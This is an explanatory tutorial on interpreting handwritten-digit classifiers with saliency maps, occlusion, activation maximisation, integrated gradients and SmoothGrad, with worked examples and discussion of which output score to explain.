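# Explaining handwritten-digit classifiers with saliency maps, occlusion and activation maximisation

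## A digit classifier, its ten output nodes and three questions to ask of it

A handwritten-digit classifier is a program that takes a small image of a single digit and returns a score for each of the ten possibilities, 0 to 9. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers fitted to examples. Even a modest network classifies about 99 digits in 100 correctly, but inspecting its numbers does not reveal how. Saliency maps, occlusion and activation maximisation are methods for finding out what such a network responds to. A saliency map shows which pixels a score is sensitive to. Occlusion hides part of the digit and records how the score changes. Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes the score as high as possible. Digits are well suited to learning all three methods because the images are tiny and the classifier is small enough to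 describe completely.

### The images

Digit classifiers are usually trained and tested on MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, divide it into 60,000 images for training a classifier and 10,000 used only to test it. Half of each part comes from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students. The employees' digits are much cleaner, so training a classifier on one group and testing it on the other would have given a misleading accuracy. No writer appears in both parts, so test accuracy measures performance on unfamiliar handwriting.

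The original scans were pure black and white. LeCun and his co-authors scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, which produced grey levels along the edges of the strokes. They then placed the digit in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels, with the centre of mass of its ink at the centre of the frame. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, from 0 for background to 255 for full ink, and programs commonly divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Most software displays the digits as white on black, although LeCun and his co-authors describe 0 as white and 255 as black. Under either display convention, 0 means "no ink" in the data, which matters whenever a method needs a value to stand for an empty pixel.

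The centring also matters because a 7 carries most of its ink at the top. If a 7 is 20 pixels tall and its centre of mass lies 8 pixels below its upper edge, centring puts its foot 2 pixels lower in the frame than the foot of an equally tall 1, whose centre of mass lies halfway down. Ink near the bottom edge is therefore some evidence against a 1, although no human reader would give it as a reason. A classifier can score well by using such cues. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the risk that high accuracy comes from artefacts in the data as a main reason for explaining classifiers.

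### The network

The software library Keras comes with an example classifier for MNIST. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) trained it to 99.7% accuracy on the training images and 99.1% on the test images, or about 90 mistakes in 10,000.

The network is built from units. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each one by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The function in this network is nearly always the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

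The first layer applies 32 filters to the image. A filter is a unit with nine weights that looks at a window of 3 by 3 pixels, and the same nine weights slide over every position in the image. Suppose that a filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, with no bias. Over a window with an empty left column and a fully inked right column it returns 3. Over blank paper or solid ink it returns 0. Over the mirror image of the edge the sum is −3, and the ReLU makes that 0 as well, so the filter responds to edges of one orientation only. (Training rarely yields filters quite so tidy.)

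A second layer of 64 filters does the same to the 32 maps that the first layer produced, reading all of them at once. Max pooling then shrinks each resulting map by keeping only the largest number in every block of 2 by 2. What remains is 9,216 numbers. A layer of 128 units takes 128 different weighted sums of them, and the ten output nodes, one for each digit, take ten weighted sums of those 128. Every unit between the pixels and the output nodes is a hidden unit. *Unit 5 Lecture 3* (2023), a programming demonstration from a university course, builds the same network and lists its size layer by layer:

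| Layer | Numbers it passes on | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| 32 filters, 3 by 3 | 26 × 26 × 32 | 320 |
| 64 filters, 3 by 3 | 24 × 24 × 64 | 18,496 |
| Max pooling, 2 by 2 | 12 × 12 × 64 | 0 |
| 128 hidden units | 128 | 1,179,776 |
| 10 output nodes | 10 | 1,290 |

The total is 1,199,882, and about 98% of it sits in the connections to the 128 hidden units.

The raw score of an output node is its logit. Logits can be any size and either sign, so a last step, the softmax, turns the ten of them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten:

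p(digit c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9))

If the logit is 8 for the digit 4, 5 for the digit 9 and 0 for each of the other eight digits, the exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 1 for each of the eight, which add up to about 3,137. The 4 then receives a probability of 0.950, the 9 receives 0.047 and each remaining digit receives about 0.0003. Real outputs are often more lopsided. After only three passes through its training data, the network in *Unit 5 Lecture 3* assigns the fifth test image, a 4, a probability of 0.9995 for the 4 and 0.0005 for the 9, with almost nothing for the other digits.

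The remaining idea is the gradient. If a score depends on many numbers, its gradient lists how fast the score changes as each number alone moves a little. The gradient of the score 2x − 3y is (2, −3), so raising x by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score and raising y by 0.1 subtracts 0.3. A ReLU passes a change on at full strength when its input is positive and blocks it when its input is negative. Different images activate different hidden units, so a network's gradient depends on the image. A pixel may have a large rate in one image and a rate of exactly zero in another.

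The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty for giving the correct digit a low probability. For each batch of training images, backpropagation works backwards from the output to compute the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights, which is how the penalty would change with each weight. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. With the weights held fixed, the same backward pass can compute the gradient of a score with respect to the 784 pixels, which explanation methods use.

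### Readable weights without evident meaning

Anyone with the file can print all 1.2 million numbers in such a network, so calling it a black box is slightly misleading. The difficulty is in interpreting the numbers. Suppose the connection from one of the 9,216 pooled numbers to one of the 128 hidden units has a weight of −0.03. A larger pooled number then makes the sum in that unit slightly smaller. But what the pooled number represents depends on a filter with 288 weights, applied to maps that other filters made, and what the hidden unit contributes depends on ten more weights, one to each output node. Explaining what the −0.03 means therefore requires describing much of the rest of the network, even though its role in the arithmetic is exact.

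A linear classifier, by comparison, has no hidden units. Each of its ten logits is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, so each digit has 784 weights, one per pixel, which can be laid out as a 28 by 28 picture. *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, an example from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows these ten pictures, with opposite colours for positive and negative weights. It uses a penalty that drives about 80% of the weights to zero, which makes the pictures easier to read. In every image, ink on a pixel with a positive weight raises the digit's logit, and ink on a pixel with a negative weight lowers it.

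Linear classifiers are less accurate, though. The scikit-learn example classifies only 82.1% of test images correctly, but it was trained on just 5,000 images and with a penalty that lowers its accuracy. LeCun and colleagues list a fairer figure for a plain linear classifier, an error rate of 12.0%. That is about 1,200 mistakes on the test set, compared with about 90 for the Keras network.

The weights in a network's first layer can be displayed in the same way. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* does this for a network with a single layer of 40 hidden units, each connected to all 784 pixels. The network classifies 95.3% of test images correctly. 3Blue1Brown, a site of animated mathematics lessons, reports that the weights in its own small digit network look "almost random", with some loose patterns, instead of showing the hoped-for little edges. The messiness may be partly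 due to training. The scikit-learn example stops early, and according to its text, longer training would give smoother pictures. Weights after the first layer can't be displayed this way, however long the training, because they connect to hidden units, which have no position in the image.

A network's accuracy does not reveal which parts of an image it relies on, either. Carter and colleagues compared their Keras network with a similarly accurate network without filters. For each confidently classified image, they looked for small sets of pixels that were sufficient on their own, meaning that the network still gave the digit a probability of at least 0.7 when all other pixels were replaced by their average values. For the digit 4, the Keras network's sufficient pixels mostly formed connected strokes covering a small portion of the digit, while the other network's were scattered across the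 whole shape. Pixels that were sufficient for one network typically were not sufficient for the other. Two classifiers can agree on nearly every test image while relying on different evidence, so finding out which evidence a network uses requires examining the trained network itself.

### Three questions

Given an image of a 4, we can ask how sensitive the score of the output node for 4 is to each pixel. The gradient of that score gives, for each of the 784 pixels, the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that pixel were slightly brighter. These rates, drawn as an image, form a saliency map.

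What if part of the digit were missing? To find out, one covers the upright of the 4 with background, runs the network again and notes how far the score drops. This method, called occlusion, needs no gradient, only the ability to run the classifier on altered images. Repeating it for patches all over the image gives a second kind of heatmap. A heatmap is any picture that assigns an importance to each pixel or patch.

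One can also ask, without reference to a particular image, what image this node would respond to most. Activation maximisation starts from some input and changes its pixels step by step to raise the node's score, usually by following the gradient. The resulting image is the node's prototype.

Saliency maps and occlusion explain the network's response to one image, so a different 4 will give a different heatmap, and neither heatmap describes 4s in general. Activation maximisation searches for a prototype that strongly activates an output node, so it describes the node rather than any particular input image. Montavon and colleagues distinguish an interpretation, which translates an abstract concept such as the class "4" into something a human can look at, from an explanation, which collects the features of a given example that contributed to the decision on it. They also show why searching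 for a prototype cannot replace explaining single images. Adding a term to the search can keep the prototype close to a chosen image, but as that term grows stronger, the prototype turns into the image and gives no new information about it. Explaining a particular 4 requires finding which of its features make the network classify it as a 4.

For a linear classifier, the distinction between the three questions hardly matters, because all three answers follow from a single picture of the weights. The gradient of a logit is that picture, whatever the input image. Blanking out part of an image lowers the logit by the sum of weight times ink over that part. The image with the highest logit has full ink wherever the weight is positive and none where it is negative. In a network with hidden units, the three methods can give answers that look quite different, even when each is calculated correctly.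 The answers also depend on whether "the score" means a logit or a softmax probability. All three questions can also be asked about a hidden unit.

The answers give what Montavon and colleagues call functional understanding, as opposed to mechanistic understanding. Functional understanding covers what the network responds to, such as which pixels raise the score for 4 and which strokes are dispensable. Mechanistic understanding covers how the network computes that response, through which hidden units and in what steps. The distinction depends on what the result describes, not on whether the method uses the network's internals. Computing a saliency map uses every active weight, but the map describes only pixels and a score, so it gives functional understanding.

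### The two-stroke node

A node small enough to compute by hand makes the distinction concrete and gives the three methods something to be checked against. Let a and b be the amounts of ink in two strokes of a digit, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully drawn), and define

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

A small network has two inputs, a and b, and one hidden unit, ReLU(1 − a − b). Its output is 1 minus the hidden unit's activity. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where a node already responds fully and further input adds nothing.

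| a | b | 1 − a − b | Hidden unit | f(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With neither stroke, the node's output is zero. Either stroke alone can raise it to its maximum, and adding the other then has no effect. Faint strokes add up until they reach that maximum, so with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 the output is 0.7. Real images can contain similar redundancy. The search that Carter and colleagues ran on the Keras network, after finding one sufficient set of pixels, looks for others that share no pixels with it. If an image has two such sets, one is spare evidence, like the second stroke here.

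The table and the rule "fires fully if either stroke is present" are functional understanding of the node, and for so simple a node they come close to being complete. They do not determine the mechanism. Consider a different node with two hidden units:

g(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

For every amount of ink between 0 and 1, g returns the same value as f. At (1, 1), for example, it computes 2 − 1 = 1. But the hidden unit in f is active when ink is missing and inactive once a full stroke is present, while both hidden units in g are inactive on blank paper. Distinguishing f from g therefore requires looking at the hidden units, since varying the strokes and recording the output gives the same results for both.

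## Choosing the output score to explain

The two-stroke node has only one output to explain, but a digit classifier has ten logits and ten probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that work on heatmaps often leaves the choice unclear, and software can make the choice without the user noticing. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that classifiers written with the PyTorch library usually leave out the softmax. Explanation tools then explain a logit, even when the method was designed to explain a probability.

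### Four candidate scores

Take again the image of a 4 with a logit of 8 for the digit 4, 5 for the digit 9 and 0 for each of the other eight. Four scores are in common use:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the 4 | z_4 | 8 |
| Softmax probability of the 4 | p_4 = exp(z_4) / (exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9)) | 0.950 |
| Log-probability of the 4 | log p_4 = z_4 − log(exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9)) | −0.051 |
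| Logit difference, 4 against 9 | z_4 − z_9 | 3 |

A digit's log-probability (using the natural logarithm) is 0 when its probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the correct digit. If the logit for 4 is 3 higher than the logit for 9, the network gives 4 about 20 times (e³) the probability of 9, whatever the other eight logits are.

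Write ∇z_c for the gradient of the logit of digit c with respect to the pixels. Differentiating the formula for the log-probability gives

∇ log p_c = ∇z_c − (p_0 ∇z_0 + p_1 ∇z_1 + … + p_9 ∇z_9)

The bracketed term is the mean of all ten logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the right-hand side equals the weighted mean of the differences ∇z_c − ∇z_k over all digits k. The log-probability therefore compares digit c with every other digit, giving more weight to the likelier ones. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of filters.

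The gradient of the probability is p_c times the gradient of the log-probability. For any one image, p_c is a single number, so the two saliency maps differ only in overall strength. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried both scores on a photograph classifier and could barely see a difference in the Grad-CAM heatmaps. They did see a difference with a method that adds up gradients over a series of images from a baseline to the input, as expected, because p_c changes along the series.

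### Why the map of a confident prediction fades

Consider a 9 that might be a 4, and ignore the other eight digits. If d = z_9 − z_4 is the logit gap, the probability of the 9 is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and its gradient is

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇d

When the gap between the two logits is 2, p = 0.88 and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.105. At a gap of 10, the factor is about 0.000045. Even if changing the ink affects both logits exactly as before, the map of the probability is more than 2,000 times weaker, because the softmax has saturated and the probability is so close to 1 that it can barely change.

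Taking the logarithm helps only when the network gives 9 a low probability. The log-probability's factor is 1 − p. At a gap of −10, where the network is sure that the digit is not a 9, this factor is nearly 1, while the probability's is 0.000045. At a gap of 2 it falls to 0.12, and at a gap of 10 it is 0.000045, the same as the probability's.

Most software rescales each map to full brightness, which hides the fading. In this two-digit case, the rescaled maps of the probability and the logit gap are identical. The fading still matters when comparing strengths across images, or when the true gradient is smaller than the noise. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that for very confident predictions, random effects left over from training can easily dominate the gradient of the penalty.

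Occlusion has the same problem, although it uses no gradient. If hiding a stroke cuts the gap between the logits for 9 and 4 from 10 to 5, it halves the network's evidence for a 9 over a 4, but the probability of a 9 drops only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

Shrikumar and colleagues met the problem in DeepLIFT, their method for dividing an output's change from a baseline among the inputs. In their example a logit is the sum of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a probability follows from it. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability has risen from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole 0.5. With both inputs at 100 the probability is still almost 1, so each gets 0.25. The first input has doubled and its credit has halved. They therefore explain the logit. (Going back to the logit undoes only the saturation of the softmax. With both strokes present, the two-stroke node has a gradient of zero before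 any softmax comes into it.)

One can also keep the comparison with the rivals and drop the fading. The gradient of the log-probability factors into

∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c) (∇z_c − Σ α_k ∇z_k)

where the sum runs over the nine other digits and α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c) is each rival's share of the remaining probability. The expression in the second bracket is what Wang and Wang call the weighted contrast. It has no factor that shrinks with confidence.

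### Evidence that two digits share

A 4 and a 9 have much of their ink in common. Suppose that in the image of the 4 above, ink on a pixel of the shared upright raises both logits by 3 per unit. Ink at the free end of the crossbar, which a 9 lacks, raises only the logit of the 4, by 1. Ink in the open top of the 4 would begin to close the loop, and it raises only the logit of the 9, by 1. The four scores rate the three pixels as follows:

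| Pixel | Logit of the 4 | Probability | Log-probability | 4 against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upright | 3 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0 |
| End of the crossbar | 1 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Open top | 0 | −0.045 | −0.047 | −1 |

The logit map marks the upright as the most important of the three, although the upright does not help distinguish a 4 from a 9. The map is blank at the open top, where ink would count against the 4. The probability and log-probability give the upright a small positive value because it helps exclude the other eight digits, which together hold about 0.25% of the probability.

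Shrikumar and colleagues correct for shared evidence by subtracting each input's mean contribution to all the classes. This removes anything that raises all ten logits equally, but little of the evidence shared by only two digits. The upright's mean effect over the ten logits is 0.6, so its score is still 2.4 after the correction, while the end of the crossbar gets 0.9. The correction is even weaker with more classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, subtracted the mean of the other classes' heatmaps in a classifier of 200 bird species and got heatmaps extremely similar to the uncorrected ones.

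Similar heatmaps for different classes are a practical problem. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that, in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, an established single-class method highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining. A version that contrasted each class with the others highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra".

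Wang and Wang tested the difference on nine photograph classifiers by changing every pixel slightly in the direction each explanation gave. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, but the probability and accuracy did not rise to match. Following the weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy the most. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the pattern. This is not very surprising, since the gradient of the probability is by definition the direction in which the probability rises fastest.

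Their bird experiment, which used only images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, is more informative. Eriksson and colleagues kept the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as favouring that second species and blurred the rest. On average, the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when the heatmap explained the logit, and to 0.76 when it explained the probability.

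### Why searches for a prototype use the logit

For activation maximisation, by contrast, researchers have long preferred the logit, or unnormalised class score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that maximised it in a network trained on photographs of 1,000 classes. They chose the logit because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. With digits, an image that gives the 4 a logit of 0 and every other digit −10 has a probability of 0.9996 for the 4. The clear 4 above has a higher logit, 8, but a lower probability, 0.950. Maximising the probability may therefore produce an image full of evidence against the other nine digits, with little in it that resembles a 4. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and reported that the results "were not visually prominent".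 Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) give the same advice in their survey, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*.

Another reason to use the logit rather than the probability for activation maximisation is that the probability saturates, so its gradient shrinks towards zero as the search succeeds. The logit also includes evidence shared between classes, which is unhelpful when explaining why the network chose 4 over 9 but useful when generating a prototype. A prototype of a 4 should have an upright, even though a 9 has one too.

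### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret raise a more basic objection to logits. Let s(x) be any function of the image x, and build a second classifier that adds it to all ten logits:

z̃_k(x) = z_k(x) + s(x) for every digit k

Adding the same function s(x) to all ten logits of a classifier doesn't change its probabilities for any image, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax are both multiplied by exp(s(x)), which cancels. The gradients of the probabilities, log-probabilities and logit differences are therefore unchanged too. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from ∇z_k to ∇z_k + ∇s, and ∇s can be anything. If s is 10 times the ink in the top left pixel, that pixel is bright in all ten logit maps. If s is −z_4, the logit of the 4 is 0 for every image, so its saliency map is always blank, even though the classifier recognises 4s as well as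 before.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a standard photograph classifier. They summed the activity in the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps of the logits moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while heatmaps of the probabilities stayed where they were.

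Further training would not repair such a network. Lerma and Lucas show that the penalty changes with the logit of digit k at the rate p_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. These rates sum to zero over the ten digits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the penalty. An ordinary network has a mild form of the same problem. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the ten weights from a hidden unit to the output nodes also sum to zero, so the average of those weights keeps its random starting value. That average affects every logit map.

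Only differences between logits affect the classification, so the logit of a single output node does not measure how strongly the image favours that digit. Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits "meaningless on their own" and advise practitioners to avoid tools based on their gradients. The same argument applies to occlusion and activation maximisation, because hiding part of an image also changes s(x), and the image that maximises z_4 need not maximise z_4 + s.

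### What can be said for logits

The argument proves that logit maps can be arbitrary, but in ordinary networks they mostly are not. To explain why, Srinivas and Fleuret observe that if the classes are equally common, exp(z_c(x)) can be read as proportional to the probability of the image x among all images of class c. The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of class c.

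They tested this reading on a classifier of small colour photographs by adding a training term that pulls the implied distribution of images towards the real one. They then made images by raising a logit and had an independently trained classifier label them. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% after the extra training and 16% after training with the opposite aim. The saliency maps also became better at identifying pixels unnecessary for classification. So logits can carry information about what a class looks like, which is useful when searching for a prototype. But the ordinary network's implied distribution was poor, because it gave noisy images higher probability than real ones.

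Wang and Wang, who favour contrastive explanations, acknowledge that logit heatmaps are better at locating the object in a photograph. In the backdoor benchmark, logits also gave better localisation for gradient-based methods, though the better choice on its overall measures varied with the method. This advantage matters little for MNIST, where the digit is the only object in the image.

Probability maps can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave of tiny height and very high frequency to the training penalty. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the log-probability by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Unlike the common shift, this slightly changes the output.

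### Matching the score to the question

The logit is the reasonable choice for generating a prototype or finding what excites one output node, but it does not give the reason for a classification. The logit difference is better for explaining why the network chose a 4 over a 9, because it does not saturate in the softmax or change when every logit shifts by the same amount. It also gives a single starting point for tracing a decision back through the hidden units. If several rivals are plausible, the log-probability takes them all into account, but its gradient fades when the prediction is confident, so the weighted contrast is better in that case. The probability itself best suits questions about the reported confidence, such as whether hiding a stroke would lower it below a threshold.

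Explaining a misclassified digit requires comparing the wrong answer with the right one. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) frames the general question as "Why P, rather than Q?" Suppose the network reads a 4 as a 9, with logits of 7 for the 9 and 6 for the 4. A map of the 9's logit would mostly show strokes that fit either digit. A map of z_9 − z_4 is positive where ink raised the 9's logit relative to the 4's, and negative where ink lowered it. If occluding a patch reduces the difference by more than 1, the 4's logit overtakes the 9's.

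The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so one can also make this map by subtracting the map for the 4 from the map for the 9. The subtraction must use signed values. Simonyan and colleagues display absolute values, and subtracting those would give 1 − 1 = 0 for a pixel that raises the 9 score by 1 and lowers the 4 score by 1, when its true effect on the difference is 2.

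## Saliency maps and the pixels a score is sensitive to

Computing the saliency map of a chosen score takes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, every unit computes its activity, and the software stores which ReLUs were active and which position held the largest number in each pooling block. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the chosen score and works back towards the pixels, multiplying by the weights. For the logit difference between 4 and 9, it starts with a 1 at the 4 logit and a −1 at the 9 logit. Inactive ReLUs set the running product to zero, and each pooling block passes the whole product to the position that held its largest number. The rates that arrive at the pixels form the map.

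The rates for the two-stroke node, f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), can be calculated by hand. With faint strokes, a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the hidden unit has an activity of 0.3 and the output is 0.7. The backward pass starts with 1 at the output and multiplies it by −1, the weight of the connection from the hidden unit. The hidden unit is active, so the −1 passes through unchanged. Each stroke connects to the hidden unit with a weight of −1, so each receives a rate of +1. With both strokes fully drawn, the hidden unit is inactive, so both rates are 0.

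The rates have signs, which programs handle differently. Simonyan and colleagues display absolute values and, for colour photographs, use the largest of each pixel's three colour values. Montavon and colleagues square the rates, which makes strong pixels stand out more, since rates of 3 and 1 become 9 and 1. For digits it is usually better to keep the sign, because without it the end of the crossbar and the open top in the earlier comparison of 4 with 9 would look the same. A pixel at 0 can only gain ink and a pixel at full ink can only lose it, so a signed map shows where adding ink to the background or erasing it from the strokes should raise the score.

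### From a digit experiment to photographs

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a classifier's decision on a single example by the gradient of the class probability, which they called an explanation vector. In an early trial of the method on handwritten digits, they used USPS, an older set of 16-by-16-pixel images, and a classifier that separated 2s from 8s. The classifier was trained on 47 twos and 53 eights, classified all of them correctly and had a 5% error rate on 100 test digits.

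Baehrens and colleagues used a support vector machine, which gives a decision but no probability to differentiate. They therefore built a stand-in, and the maps show its gradient rather than the original classifier's. The stand-in estimates the probability of an 8 from the labels that the original classifier gives to similar images, with closer images counting for more. They tuned how quickly this influence falls off with distance until the stand-in reproduced the original's labels, and the two disagreed on only 2% of the test digits.

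For some 2s, the digit's strokes matched part of an 8, and the map showed the rest of the 8. Adding ink there would make the classifier answer "8", so the absence of those strokes was a reason for the answer "2". Other 2s also needed some ink removed to become an 8, and the map marked that ink with the opposite sign. One training image labelled "2" was actually a dash included by mistake, and its map showed what to add and remove to turn it into an 8.

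Baehrens and colleagues also produced series of artificial digits by taking equal steps along each map. Many 2s turned into 8s this way, but some 8s never became 2s, probably because they lay deep among the other 8s. The maps were less pronounced on the test digits. These findings come from inspecting a few dozen pictures, but they showed that a gradient can point to missing strokes, which several later methods cannot do.

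They also described the method's main weakness, which is that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, even though the classifier may depend heavily on the pixels there. Second derivatives can still identify the direction that matters, but not which way to move along it. If the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero and don't identify a direction.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to a deep network, crediting Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique. Their starting point was a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. Near a given image I₀, a network's score S is approximately linear too:

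S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

The saliency map is w, the weights of the linear classifier that best approximates the network for very small changes to the image I₀. One backward pass gives w, so there is no need to train a separate linear classifier.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps located objects by using them as a starting point for outlining the object in a photograph. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, where a photograph counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winning entry, which had learned from marked object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. The result shows that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but not that they fall on the parts the network used. Simonyan and colleagues expected the maps to cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

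### The score's slope and the score itself

A saliency map shows how the score would change if the pixels changed, not what produced the score. The difference is clearest in a linear classifier. Its map for the digit 4 is always the picture of the weights for 4, so it contains no information about the input image, and a pixel can be bright in the map where the image has no ink.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. The gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, whereas a user normally wants to know what makes it a car. They also show that the map's squared rates add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the score is, and not to the score itself.

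The two-stroke node's slope doesn't follow its score. Its saliency map is brightest on blank paper, when the node isn't responding, and black when both strokes are drawn and the node responds fully.

### Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient times input brings the image back in by multiplying each rate by the pixel's value:

R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear classifier, R_i is exactly what pixel i contributed, and these values add up to the logit minus its bias. Montavon and colleagues show that they also add up exactly to the logit in a ReLU network without biases. Real networks have biases, and for these Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, show that a logit is the sum of gradient times input over all pixels, plus the sum of gradient times bias over all biases. For the two-stroke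 node with both strokes present, the pixel part is 0 and the bias part is 1, so neither stroke gets any credit. Multiplying by the input therefore does not solve the saturation problem.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, was designed to deal with it. The method picks a baseline x′, for images usually a black one, and brings the image in gradually. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′), which for a black baseline is a faded copy of the digit. It averages each pixel's rate over all these inputs and multiplies by the pixel's total change:

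IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the two-stroke node at (1, 1), with blank paper as the baseline, the input along the path is (α, α). The node's rate of change with respect to each stroke is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the ink adds up to a full stroke, and 0 after that. The average rate is 0.5, so each stroke gets 0.5. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Ten evenly spaced steps, at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, also give 0.5 here, because five fall on each side of α = 0.5.

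The two shares add up to 1, which is the node's output minus its output for blank paper. This property, called completeness, holds in general. Bau (2024) explains in his lecture notes *Salience Maps* that this is because the sum over all pixels is a line integral of the gradient, which equals the difference between the function's values at the two ends of the path.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages as well, but over the neighbourhood of the image. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the mean of their maps:

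SG(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + ε_n)]

Each ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), σ is usually 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes SmoothGrad as a response to two problems. Gradients fluctuate between nearly identical images, and they don't show the strong overall effect of some features because the score has saturated. The two-stroke node suggests that SmoothGrad helps with saturation only near the edge. The table uses σ = 0.2, an unlimited number of copies and a blank baseline, and each cell gives the values for the two strokes.

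| Strokes (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.36, 0.36 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0002, 0.0002 |

At (0.6, 0.5) the node has only just saturated, and more than a third of the noisy copies fall where ink still changes its output, compared with only about one in 5,000 at (1, 1).

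Integrated gradients gives the most sensible row at (1, 1), but the values 0.5 and 0.5 don't show that either stroke alone would be enough. A node that returns (a + b)/2 gets the same values, even though both strokes are needed for its full output. The equal split also depends on fading both strokes in together. If the path draws a in full before adding b, a gets 1 and b gets 0, which still add up to the correct total.

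Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend the method with axioms, general requirements that any explanation should meet. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel gets some credit. Completeness guarantees sensitivity. Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function have identical maps. The plain gradient also satisfies implementation invariance, so with either method, the node g from the first section, which has two hidden units, always has the same maps as f.

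*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports the stronger claim that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying a certain list of axioms. But this depends on which axioms are chosen. In a 2026 survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such map depends on assumptions, such as the baseline and the path, and that anyone who publishes a map should state them. Their literature search mostly stops at the end of 2024, so the survey takes stock of existing methods more than it reports better ones.

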